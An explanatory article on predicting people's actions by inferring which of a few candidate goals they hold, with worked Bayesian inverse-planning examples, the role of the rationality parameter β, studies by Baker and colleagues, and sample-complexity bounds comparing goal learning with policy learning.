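# Predicting human behaviour from a small set of candidate utility functions

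## What does it mean to predict people from a few possible goals?

A utility function scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. Predicting a person's behaviour from a small set of candidate utility functions means assuming that one of them describes what the person wants, estimating which one, and working out what someone with that utility function would do next. The main alternative is to learn from many examples what people do in each situation, without modelling what they want. Both approaches matter to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, because a machine that works among people has to anticipate what they will do.

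Suppose a household robot is crossing a kitchen when a woman walks in. She is heading for the coffee machine, the refrigerator or the sink, and the robot needs to predict where she will step next so it can keep out of her way.

The robot could predict her next step from a table of habits. To make the table, somebody records many people crossing this kitchen. Each row lists a situation ("beside the table, facing the window, cup in hand") and the share of people who then went left, right or straight on. The robot looks up the row that matches her situation. The table doesn't include people's reasons for moving as they did, so if the owner moves the refrigerator to the opposite wall, many rows become wrong and somebody has to record people again.

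Alternatively, the robot could start with a floor plan and a list of the three things she might want. It would compute the route a sensible person would take to each and compare those routes with her steps so far, which is called inverse planning. If the owner moves the refrigerator, the robot has to recompute the routes from a corrected floor plan, but it doesn't need new recordings.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the same contrast for a robot that must drive across a city as quickly as possible. Behaviour cloning, which learns a policy directly from examples of situations and actions, copies the expert driver's right turn at a particular intersection. Inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function from observed behaviour, looks for the features that best explain the expert's routes. In *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), Rudenko, Palmieri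 and colleagues classify methods for forecasting how pedestrians, cyclists and cars move. They call methods like the habit table "pattern-based" and methods like the goal list "planning-based". They also describe "physics-based" methods, which project a person's present motion forward. This may work for the next half second in the kitchen, but it can't predict that she is about to turn.

### The terms, in the kitchen

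The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which represents someone making one choice after another. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as by far the most popular way to model the person being observed.

A *state*, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the floor tile she stands on, whether she holds a cup, and where the chairs are. An *action*, a, is something she can do there, such as stepping left. The model of the environment is a function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For somebody crossing a room, this is little more than the floor plan. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in every state she might face, so a complete habit table is a policy.

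A utility function that scores single steps goes by the name of *reward function*, R(s, a). The value of following policy π from state s is the total reward that she can expect along the way:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *planner* is the procedure, including any errors, that she is assumed to use to turn a reward function into actions. The simplest planner makes no errors and follows whichever policy has the highest value. The *candidate set* is the finite list of utility functions that the robot treats as possible for her. Here it has three members, each rewarding arrival at a different object.

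A common version of inverse reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi describe it, represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and searches over all possible weights rather than a short list of candidates. Many different reward functions can then explain the same behaviour equally well. One of them gives zero reward to everything, which makes every route across the kitchen equally good. A short candidate set removes much of this ambiguity because somebody has decided beforehand that she wants coffee, food or water, and an observer only has to infer which from her steps.

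### Why a goal alone predicts nothing

Even if the robot knows that she wants coffee, it also needs to know what is in her way to predict where she will step. If reaching the coffee machine has a reward of 10 and each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting, the four-step route to the left of the table is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the six-step route to the right is worth 10 − 6 = 4. A planner that makes no errors goes left. If a chair in the left-hand gap lengthens the shortest route on that side to nine steps, going left is worth only 1 and going right is still worth 4, so the prediction changes to right even though her goal is the same.

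The forecast also depends on the planner. If she is half asleep and takes whichever way she took yesterday, the chair won't affect her route until she bumps into it. The forecast also depends on what she believes the floor plan to be. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. His liking for coffee explains the trip only when combined with his belief that Starbucks has coffee and the office has none. If a robot knew of a full pot down the corridor and assumed that Franz knew too, it would wrongly predict that he would go there, even though it had his goal right.

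A prediction needs a goal, a planner and a model of the environment as the person sees it. An error in any of these can make the prediction wrong, and it may be hard for an observer to tell which one was wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of this kind of prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three "stances" that an opponent might take towards a chess-playing computer. The opponent could try to predict its moves by tracing its circuits (the physical stance) or following its program (the design stance), but against a good program both are hopeless in practice. The opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational given the rules and aims of chess, which Dennett called the intentional stance. This stance also works for animals. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at the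 other can predict which way the mouse will run, without knowing anything about its training. The prediction assumes that the mouse acts sensibly on what it sees and wants. Without that assumption, the observer has "no predictive power at all", because the mouse might do something utterly stupid.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) turned the stance into a procedure in *True Believers*. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires. The modern version does roughly the same by using a planner that makes errors.

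To show how much calculation the procedure avoids, Dennett imagined Martians who can predict human bodies particle by particle. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens in between, down to the braking that avoids a collision at an intersection five miles away. The human can skip these calculations because most changes in the details would not stop the plan.

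This is an easy case because Mrs Gardner nearly states the goal, whereas a robot watching a silent walker has to infer it. It is also a thought experiment, so it doesn't measure how many fewer observations are needed when the goal is known. Dennett acknowledged that such forecasts can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words. In a typical chess position, they narrow a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. That level of detail may be enough to decide which side of a table a robot should leave free, but too little to predict which hand a person will use to reach for a cup.

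*True Believers* also describes a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett observed that this prediction is worthless because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A goal therefore belongs in the candidate set if it predicts steps that nobody used to choose it.

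Economists came to a similar idea while trying to measure preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by what people choose, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and so founded the theory of revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in banishing mental states. Still, the method that grew out of his theory resembles the robot's. An economist writes down a family of utility functions with a few unknown parameters, estimates the parameters from observed choices, and uses the result to predict choices among options nobody has offered yet.

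In machine learning, the idea became inverse reinforcement learning. A survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), traces the first proposal to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed it as a problem for learning machines in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They hoped the method would help machines learn skills from demonstrations and help scientists work out what natural systems such as animals are optimising. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that a reward function defines a task more succinctly than a policy does.

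### Predicting a person and serving a person

A system that helps people, or just stays out of their way, has to act before they have finished acting. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car joining a crowded motorway, which can merge safely only if it has some idea of how the driver alongside trades speed against safety. Rudenko and colleagues note that service robots face the same problem at lower speeds and with little computing power on board. An assistant has to do more than avoid collisions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a robot works with a person who wants a particular meal but cannot tell the robot which one. The robot can help only to the extent that it can infer the meal from what the person does.

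None of this requires the robot to want what the person wants. As *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out, a robot can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that adopted a person's utility function unchanged would compete with that person for coffee. The paper instead gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and the robot gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. The human knows which of a set of possible reward functions is the true one, while the robot starts with only a probability for each.

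The same utility function can thus be used to predict people or as the objective a system maximises, and the standard for a good one differs between these uses. For prediction, a candidate belongs on the list if people act on it, whether or not anyone approves of it. A robot in a house with a toddler should consider that the child may want to touch the hot stove, but it should not help the child do so. If a candidate is mistaken, a predictor that uses it makes a bad forecast, while a system built to maximise it works to bring about the wrong outcome.

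Maximising a person's utility also requires knowing which part of their behaviour is error. Suppose a man burns his toast every morning. He may want it burnt and cook well, or want it golden and cook badly. Both explanations predict burnt toast, so a predictor can use either, but an assistant that makes the toast for him has to choose between them. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes a project more demanding than forecasting. The aim is to use human behaviour to learn a utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI system maximising it could do better for them than they do for themselves. Much work on inverse reinforcement learning aims only to imitate people, which at best matches their performance. Success at forecasting is weak evidence that anyone has found what people really value.

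### Data, computation and human work

The argument for predicting people from a few possible goals is about how much data, computation and human work the method needs. The data are observations of people, and the computation turns those observations into a forecast. The human work is specifying the model. Someone has to list the candidate goals, decide how likely each one is before any evidence comes in, choose a planner and describe the environment.

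In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour cloning is data-hungry and brittle because it tries to learn what a person might do in every possible state. They say that methods that infer a goal from a given set of hypotheses need fewer observations, but require heavy computation while the person is acting, and people must supply the hypotheses and the prior probabilities. Jha and colleagues propose an alternative to both, in which a language model writes short programs that describe people's routines, so they have some reason to emphasise the drawbacks. Still, the kitchen example shows the same tradeoff. The robot needs many recorded crossings to fill the habit table, but almost no computation to consult it. With the goal list, the robot may need to see only a few of her steps, but it has to plan a route to every object on the list and plan again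 whenever a chair moves.

They group inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning as methods that need a lot of data, even though inverse reinforcement learning also explains behaviour by reward. A method that must learn a reward function from a large space of possibilities can still need many demonstrations. Much of the expected saving in data therefore comes from using a short list of goals, which people write by hand from what they already know. The person who wrote "coffee, food or water" had already watched people in kitchens for years. The robot does not have to repeat those observations, but its list leaves out other goals, such as that of a woman who has come in to open the window.

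## How does a candidate set produce a prediction?

The standard procedure for turning the list of goals into a forecast has four steps. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses it to model how people interpret one another's movements. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same steps to steer a robot around several people at once.

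1. Plan for each goal. For every goal g on the list, compute Q_g(s, a), the total reward that a person who wants g can expect if she takes action a in state s and then carries on towards g.

2. Turn the values into probabilities. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability

 P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

 where the sum runs over every action a′ open to her in state s, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

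3. Watch one action and update the goals by Bayes' rule. Multiply each goal's current probability by the probability that somebody with that goal would have done what she just did, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

 new P(g) = P(a | s, g) × old P(g) / Σ [P(a | s, g′) × old P(g′)], summing over all goals g′.

4. Average the forecasts. The chance that she does a next is Σ P(a | s, g) × P(g), which weights each goal's forecast by how probable that goal now is.

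After her next action, the robot repeats steps 3 and 4. It can keep the plans from step 1 as long as the floor plan stays the same.

The formula in step 2 contains most of the assumptions about how people behave. The exponential is always positive, so every action has a nonzero probability and a single odd step can never rule out a goal. Only the differences between values affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every value multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

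### Seven cells and three goals

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right. A printer is at cell 1, a noticeboard at cell 4 and a lift at cell 7. The robot assigns each a probability of 1/3 of being her goal. She starts at cell 4, and at each moment she can go left, wait or go right. The value of an action is minus the distance left to the goal after she takes it, and β = 1.

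If she wants the printer, going left takes her to cell 3, two cells away from it, so going left has a value of −2. Waiting has a value of −3 and going right −4. The exponentials of these values are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018, which add up to 0.203, so the chance that she goes left is 0.135 / 0.203 = 0.665. If she wants the noticeboard, she is already there, so waiting has a value of 0 and a step either way has a value of −1. The chance that she goes left is then 0.368 / (0.368 + 1 + 0.368) = 0.212. If she wants the lift, the chances of going left and right are the same as for the printer, but swapped.

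| Her goal | Left | Wait | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer (cell 1) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Noticeboard (cell 4) | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Lift (cell 7) | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

Before she has moved, averaging each column gives the robot a nearly even forecast of 0.32 for left, 0.36 for wait and 0.32 for right.

She steps left. The three goals each started with a probability of one third, so these cancel and the robot only has to divide each entry in the "left" column by the column's total, 0.967. The new probabilities are 0.665 / 0.967 = 0.69 for the printer, 0.212 / 0.967 = 0.22 for the noticeboard and 0.090 / 0.967 = 0.09 for the lift.

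She steps left again, from cell 3 to cell 2. Somebody who wanted the printer would do this with probability 0.665, as before. For the noticeboard, which is now behind her, the values of left, wait and right are −2, −1 and 0, so the chance of left is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.368 + 1) = 0.090. It is also 0.090 for the lift. The products are:

- printer: 0.688 × 0.665 = 0.458
- noticeboard: 0.219 × 0.090 = 0.020
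- lift: 0.093 × 0.090 = 0.008

They add up to 0.486, and dividing by that total gives 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02.

The chance that she steps left a third time, from cell 2 to the printer, is then 0.942 × 0.665 + 0.041 × 0.090 + 0.017 × 0.090 = 0.63. The chance that she waits is 0.24, and the chance that she turns back is 0.12.

Over two steps, the predicted chance of going left has risen from 0.32 to 0.63, and more watching would hardly raise it. Even a robot that was certain that she wants the printer would put the chance at only 0.665, because with β = 1 a person who wants the printer fails to step towards it a third of the time. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the randomness in her steps rather than from doubt about her goal.

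The corridor example simplifies the planning slightly by calculating values as if she walks straight to her goal after the next action. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) instead computes the expected cost for someone who keeps making Boltzmann errors all the way, so a route with many chances to go wrong counts as longer.

A robot usually needs to predict more than one step ahead. Lu and colleagues do this by simulating many walkers. Each walker draws a goal according to the current probabilities, keeps it, and takes a series of Boltzmann-rational steps. The share of walkers on a floor tile at a given moment is the forecast for that tile. The robot should plan around these shares rather than the walkers' average position. Before she has moved, the average position in the corridor is cell 4 at every future moment, although two of her three goals would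 take her away from it.

### What β changes

Here is the same walk, two steps to the left from cell 4, with four values of β.

| β | Chance of printer after one step | After two steps | Predicted chance of a third step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

When β is 0, she moves at random whatever she wants, so the robot can't infer her goal from her steps or use her goal to predict them. As β grows, she comes closer to always taking the best action. With a large β, the robot therefore settles on a goal sooner and then expects her to pursue it more strictly.

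This makes a large β risky. Each step left multiplies the odds of the printer against the lift by exp(2β), which is about 7 when β = 1 and about 400 when β = 3. Suppose she wants the printer but first steps right to let a colleague pass. With β = 1, the printer's probability falls to 0.09, and two steps left make it the most likely goal again. With β = 3, it falls to 0.002, and the robot gives the lift a probability of 0.95.

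*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) tests in simulation how a wrong β affects forecasts. The target moved among obstacles on a grid of 81 by 61 points, with 45 candidate goals, and changed its goal along the way. When the target's true β was 8 and the predictor assumed 1, the forecasts were too spread out. When the true β was 2 and the predictor assumed 8, the forecasts were overconfident and the goal probabilities changed sharply from one moment to the next.

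They then ran 500 random trajectories and counted how often the target was in the patch of floor that the predictor rated most likely, averaged over the next 20 steps. A predictor that assumed one unchanging goal and a fixed β of 4 was right 33% of the time. Allowing the goal to change raised this to 55%, and estimating β as well raised it to 61%. Estimating β without allowing the goal to change gave only 34%, because the predictor couldn't distinguish a change of goal from carelessness. The simulated targets obeyed the Boltzmann formula, so these figures show how much a wrong β matters when the rest of the model is right, not how well the formula fits people.

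The robot can estimate β by treating it as another unknown, like the goal. Lu and colleagues describe a shopper in a grocery store whose possible goals are the locations of the items. They allow β to be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 and assign a probability to each combination of goal and β. The robot then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as it did for the three goals in the corridor. If the shopper walks straight to the milk, the probability that the goal is milk and β is 1.5 rises. If the shopper wanders, the combinations with a low β become more probable.

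*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its own model, although the more natural reading is that β measures how rational the person is. In one example, a person walking towards a known goal swerves around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about. She is behaving sensibly, but under the robot's model the swerve looks like a mistake. The estimate of β drops, the forecast spreads out, and the robot leaves her more room. The same thing can happen when she is heading for a goal that isn't on the list. Treating β as confidence in the model seems better for prediction, because a low β may come from her carelessness or from a gap in the model, and it is often impossible to tell which from her steps alone.

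β also depends on the units. If each cell is half a metre long and the robot measures distance in metres, every value halves and β has to double to give the same forecast. A β estimated in one model can't simply be copied into another.

The modeller has to choose the list of actions as carefully as the goals, because it also affects the prediction. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the Boltzmann formula treats behaviour as a choice among the available alternatives, so adding near-copies of one alternative takes probability away from the others. For a person who wants the printer, splitting "wait" in the corridor into "wait facing left" and "wait facing right" would lower the probability that she steps left from 0.67 to 0.53, although nothing about her has changed.

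### When the corridor is blocked

The next day she is back at cell 4. The robot assumes she wants the same thing as before, so it starts from yesterday's probabilities of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. If the corridor were clear, it would predict a 0.64 chance that she goes left. But somebody stacked boxes between cells 2 and 3 overnight, and the only way to the printer is now through a back passage that leaves from cell 7 and takes ten steps.

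From cell 4 the printer is now 3 + 10 = 13 steps away. Going left leaves 14 steps, waiting leaves 13 and going right leaves 12. The values are −14, −13 and −12, and the formula gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. After averaging over the three goals, the robot predicts that she will go right with probability 0.65 and left with probability just under 0.10. The prediction has reversed without any new observations of her. As in the example of Franz and his coffee, it holds only if she has the same information as the robot.

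A habit table has no row for the blocked corridor, and its nearest row, "cell 4, corridor clear", says left.

A goal combined with a planner carries over to the blocked corridor, but a separate table of habits for each goal would not. Baker and colleagues make this objection to an earlier model that learned a policy for each goal from observation. Such a model can recognise goals and predict actions while the surroundings stay fixed, but it can't be used to work out how the policy should change when the surroundings do. Trained neural networks can have the same problem. Yin and colleagues describe the policies these networks learn as tightly coupled to the layout, so the policies need retraining when the scene changes. They add that newer training methods transfer better between scenes, though the patterns met in training still limit them.

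Infants seem to expect a route to change when an obstacle moves. Baker and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues, in which infants watched a coloured circle "jump" over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way and showed the circle taking either the old curved path or a new straight one. The infants looked longer at the curved path, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Infants who had seen the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths. If infants had only learned which movement to expect, the familiar curve should not have surprised the first group. The inverse planning model gives the same pattern. It assigns the straight path a much higher probability if the circle had been jumping over an obstacle. If nothing had been in the way,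 the model infers that the circle may have the goal of passing through a point along the curve, and it gives the two paths similar probabilities.

### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested the algorithm as a theory of how people understand actions. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and judged its goal. Because the researchers drew the dot's path themselves, the experiments measure how closely the algorithm agrees with human observers, including any mistakes they make. They do not measure how well goals predict what real people do.

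The researchers compared models that differ in what counts as a goal. In the fixed-goal model, the dot heads for one place until it gets there, as in the corridor, so the model can only treat detours as error. In the changing-goals model, the dot can switch goals after any step with some small probability. In the subgoal model, it can visit one other place on the way. They also tried a rule of thumb that takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards and ignores the rest of the path.

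In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with three goals marked A, B and C and a wall in the middle. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some walls had a gap. A dot heading for B would have gone through the gap, so when the dot walked around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest steps suited both equally well. The three planning models reproduced this preference, but the rule of thumb did not. If the dot then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once. The changing-goals model did too, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely.

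In the second experiment, another 16 participants saw the whole path and judged what the dot had been after at an earlier point.

The third experiment tested prediction. Its 23 participants saw up to four complete paths by the same dot, then rated which of two paths it would take from a new starting point, a direct one or one through a place it seemed to favour. People came to expect the detour when the dot had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through that place. They expected the direct path when a wall explained the bend in the earlier paths, or when those paths had no such place in common.

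The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers cross-validated the correlations so that models with more adjustable parameters would not have an unfair advantage.

| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
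| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb comes within 0.01 of the best model in the first column. When somebody walks straight to a visible object, looking at where she is heading works about as well as inverse planning. The two methods differ in the minority of cases where the earlier part of the path matters, and they differ most when the observer has to predict movement from a new starting point.

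The last column also shows how much the predictions depend on the choice of candidates. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path, so its predictions were unrelated to what people expected. The changing-goals model treated each detour as a change of goal and then predicted more changes at random. Only the subgoal model could represent "go to the triangle by way of this square", but it had no advantage in the other two experiments. No single model was best in every experiment, so a robot's designer would have to decide which kinds of goal to include or let the robot work it out.

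With enough subgoals, a model can explain any path perfectly by supposing that the dot wanted to visit every square it crossed, but such an explanation predicts nothing. The usual safeguard is to give complicated goals a low prior probability, so that it takes repeated evidence to make them likely. People did something similar in Baker and colleagues' earlier study, where 16 observers watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese, each time through the same unmarked spot. After one run, the observers still expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting place, but with each further run they became more confident that it would go through the spot.

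People's judgements are less useful for finding the right β. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) reports how well an earlier version of the changing-goals model matched people's ratings of the current goal at six values of β between 0.25 and 4. With a one-in-four chance of switching goals at each step, the correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 at all six values. In the corridor, a change of that size in β takes the robot from barely favouring the printer to being nearly sure of it.

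*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a task in which people benefit from forecasting well. Participants hunted for treasure in a maze and could accept a small penalty to watch another player, who knew where the useful objects were. One model inferred the other player's goal, simulated that player's next moves and stopped watching once seeing those moves would no longer help. Its watching times had a correlation of 0.83 with those of participants. Models that left out the goal inference matched poorly and watched for too long. The other player was again a computer character, so the result concerns how people forecast an agent built to pursue a goal.

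## Why should a few goals take less data to learn than a policy?

The argument that goals take less data to learn than policies is that goals are shorter to describe. Ng and Russell (2000), as quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this a "presupposition" of the field of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn to act by maximising reward. It may hold for only some behaviour, so it helps to measure how succinct a reward function is.

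### Counting policies and goals

Suppose a room is a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and a person in any cell can step up, down, left or right. A deterministic policy names one action for every cell, so there are 4^100 such policies, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Specifying the action for one cell takes two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits, so specifying a whole policy takes 200 bits. If the person's only goal is to reach a particular cell, there are 100 possible goals, and specifying one takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

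An error-free planner with a fixed rule for breaking ties turns each goal into one policy, so the 100 goals correspond to only 100 of the 4^100 possible policies. Most of the others would send her round in circles. This count leaves out the information in the planner and the floor plan, so a goal is a short description of her behaviour only for a robot that already has both.

A standard theorem links the length of a list to the data needed to choose from it. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes on machine learning theory, prove it for a finite list H of hypotheses, each of which makes a definite prediction in every situation. The learner picks any hypothesis that agrees with all n examples. If

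n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen hypothesis is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new situations.

The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. It agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all n examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the bound.

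For an error rate of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound gives these numbers:

| What the robot treats as possible | Hypotheses | Bits | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy, 10 × 10 grid | 4^100 | 200 | 1,416 |
| Any single-cell goal, 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 6.6 | 76 |
| Any policy, 100 × 100 grid | 4^10,000 | 20,000 | 138,659 |
| Any single-cell goal, 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 13.3 | 122 |
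| Eight listed goals, either grid | 8 | 3 | 51 |

In a room with a hundred times as many cells, the robot needs about a hundred times as many examples to learn a policy, but the number for single-cell goals rises only from 76 to 122. With a fixed list of eight goals, the number is 51 whatever the size of the room. Lengthening the list adds few examples, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. Going from eight goals to 100 adds 25 examples. If the person could also be using any of three planners, the eight goals become 24 combinations of goal and planner, and the bound rises from 51 to 62.

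These numbers of examples are enough, but a learner may need far fewer. Because the policy is deterministic, a habit table needs only one observation to learn the action for a cell. If the examples come from random cells, about 270 of them have a 95% chance of covering at least 90 of the 100 cells, which brings the error rate down to 10% or less. The bound for goals is loose too. If every step takes her closer to her goal, one step left from the sixth column rules out all the goals in columns six to ten, which is half the list.

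Counting bits also gives a lower bound on the number of observations needed, to compare with these upper bounds. Each observed step shows which of four actions the robot took, so it carries at most two bits. Identifying the policy exactly therefore takes at least 100 observations, and identifying the goal takes at least four. The gap is large by either bound, but its exact size depends on which situations the robot sees.

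Learning takes less data because the list of candidates is short. Any list of 100 policies would have the same bound, including 100 habit tables recorded from 100 people. Goals are a promising way to shorten the list because people plausibly act on them, and because the same goals still apply when the furniture moves. There are other ways to shorten it. For example, a neural network trained by behaviour cloning does not treat all 4^100 policies equally. It tends to predict similar actions in similar situations, which also reduces the data it needs. The figure of 1,416 is a weak baseline because it is for a learner that assumes nothing about how people move.

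### What the bound takes for granted

The theorem requires some hypothesis on the list to agree with every example, which is guaranteed only if the true one is on the list. If she has come to open the window and that goal is not on the list, her steps will eventually contradict every candidate. The robot can still choose the candidate that fits best, but the theorem no longer limits how often that candidate is wrong.

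Real people also make mistakes, so even the right goal will mispredict some of their steps. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from the true average, gives a bound for this case. With n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²) examples, each hypothesis's error rate on the examples is within ε of its true error rate, again with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same ε and δ, that takes 415 examples for the 100 goals and 7,116 for the policies. Allowing for mistakes raises both numbers about fivefold, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same.

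Both bounds assume independent examples, but steps along a single walk are not independent, because each begins where the last one ended. The tenth step towards the printer adds little information to the first nine, so 76 steps by one person on one afternoon provide less information than 76 steps from random places in the room.

The list also has to be complete before the data come in. Schapire and Mittal include an invalid second proof that appears to remove the length of the list from the bound. It treats the chosen hypothesis as if it had been fixed in advance, when the learner chose it to fit the examples. A designer who watches a woman cross the room and then adds whichever goal explains her path makes the same mistake. For the bound to hold, the list must then include every goal the designer might have added, which makes it much longer than the list on paper. Dennett's lectern is an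 extreme case, since its beliefs and desires were chosen to fit what it was already doing.

Finally, new situations have to resemble the old ones. Suppose she is heading for the printer, but the robot has settled on the noticeboard in the next cell. From almost everywhere in the room the same steps suit both, so the forecasts are good and the bound holds. If somebody then puts up a partition between the printer and the noticeboard, the routes to them differ from many starting points, and the forecasts fail. To predict her in the altered room, the robot needs the right goal, not just one that was right 90% of the time, and finding it takes examples that distinguish the printer from its neighbours. Ng and Russell call the reward function "succinct", "robust" and "transferable", but the count supports only "succinct". The other two need the further assumption that the robot has found the true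 goal, or one that predicts the same behaviour in the new surroundings.

### Goals as weighted features

Many goals do not fit on a list. A driver trades speed against comfort, following distance and a preference for one lane, and the possible trade-offs are infinite in number. Abbeel and Ng treat the reward as a weighted sum of k known features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

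One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 in a collision. The driver's weights are unknown and could take infinitely many values, so ln|H| is infinite and the earlier bound is useless.

They get round this by asking how much of each feature the driver collects. For a policy π, the feature expectations are the k discounted totals

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ],

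and the value of the policy is the weights multiplied by these totals, w · μ(π). If a learner finds a policy with the same totals as the driver's, it earns the same reward as the driver whatever the weights are. So the learner only has to estimate k averages from the demonstrations. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each average gives the bound

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where m is the number of demonstrated trajectories (whole journeys rather than single steps) that suffice to come within ε of the driver's value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of features appears in the bound, but the number of states does not.

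The algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until this margin is at most ε.

Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. Each block was one feature, and only about a tenth of the blocks carried reward. A move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared the algorithm with three simple ways of learning the policy. One copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block from the expert's actions there.

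The reward-learning algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying method needed. The rules for whole blocks did better than copying when data was scarce, but they never reached the expert's level because the best action varies within a block. Learning a policy directly means choosing between a large set of policies, which takes a lot of data, and a small set, which may leave out the right one. When the researchers specified which blocks carried reward, the reward-learning algorithm needed even fewer trajectories.

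The bound is very loose. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible value, it comes to about 100,000 trajectories at 95% confidence. It is more useful for showing what the data requirement depends on than for estimating how much data to collect. The experiment favoured reward learning, because the simulated expert was optimal, its reward was an exact sum of the 64 features, and the algorithm was given the rules of the grid in advance.

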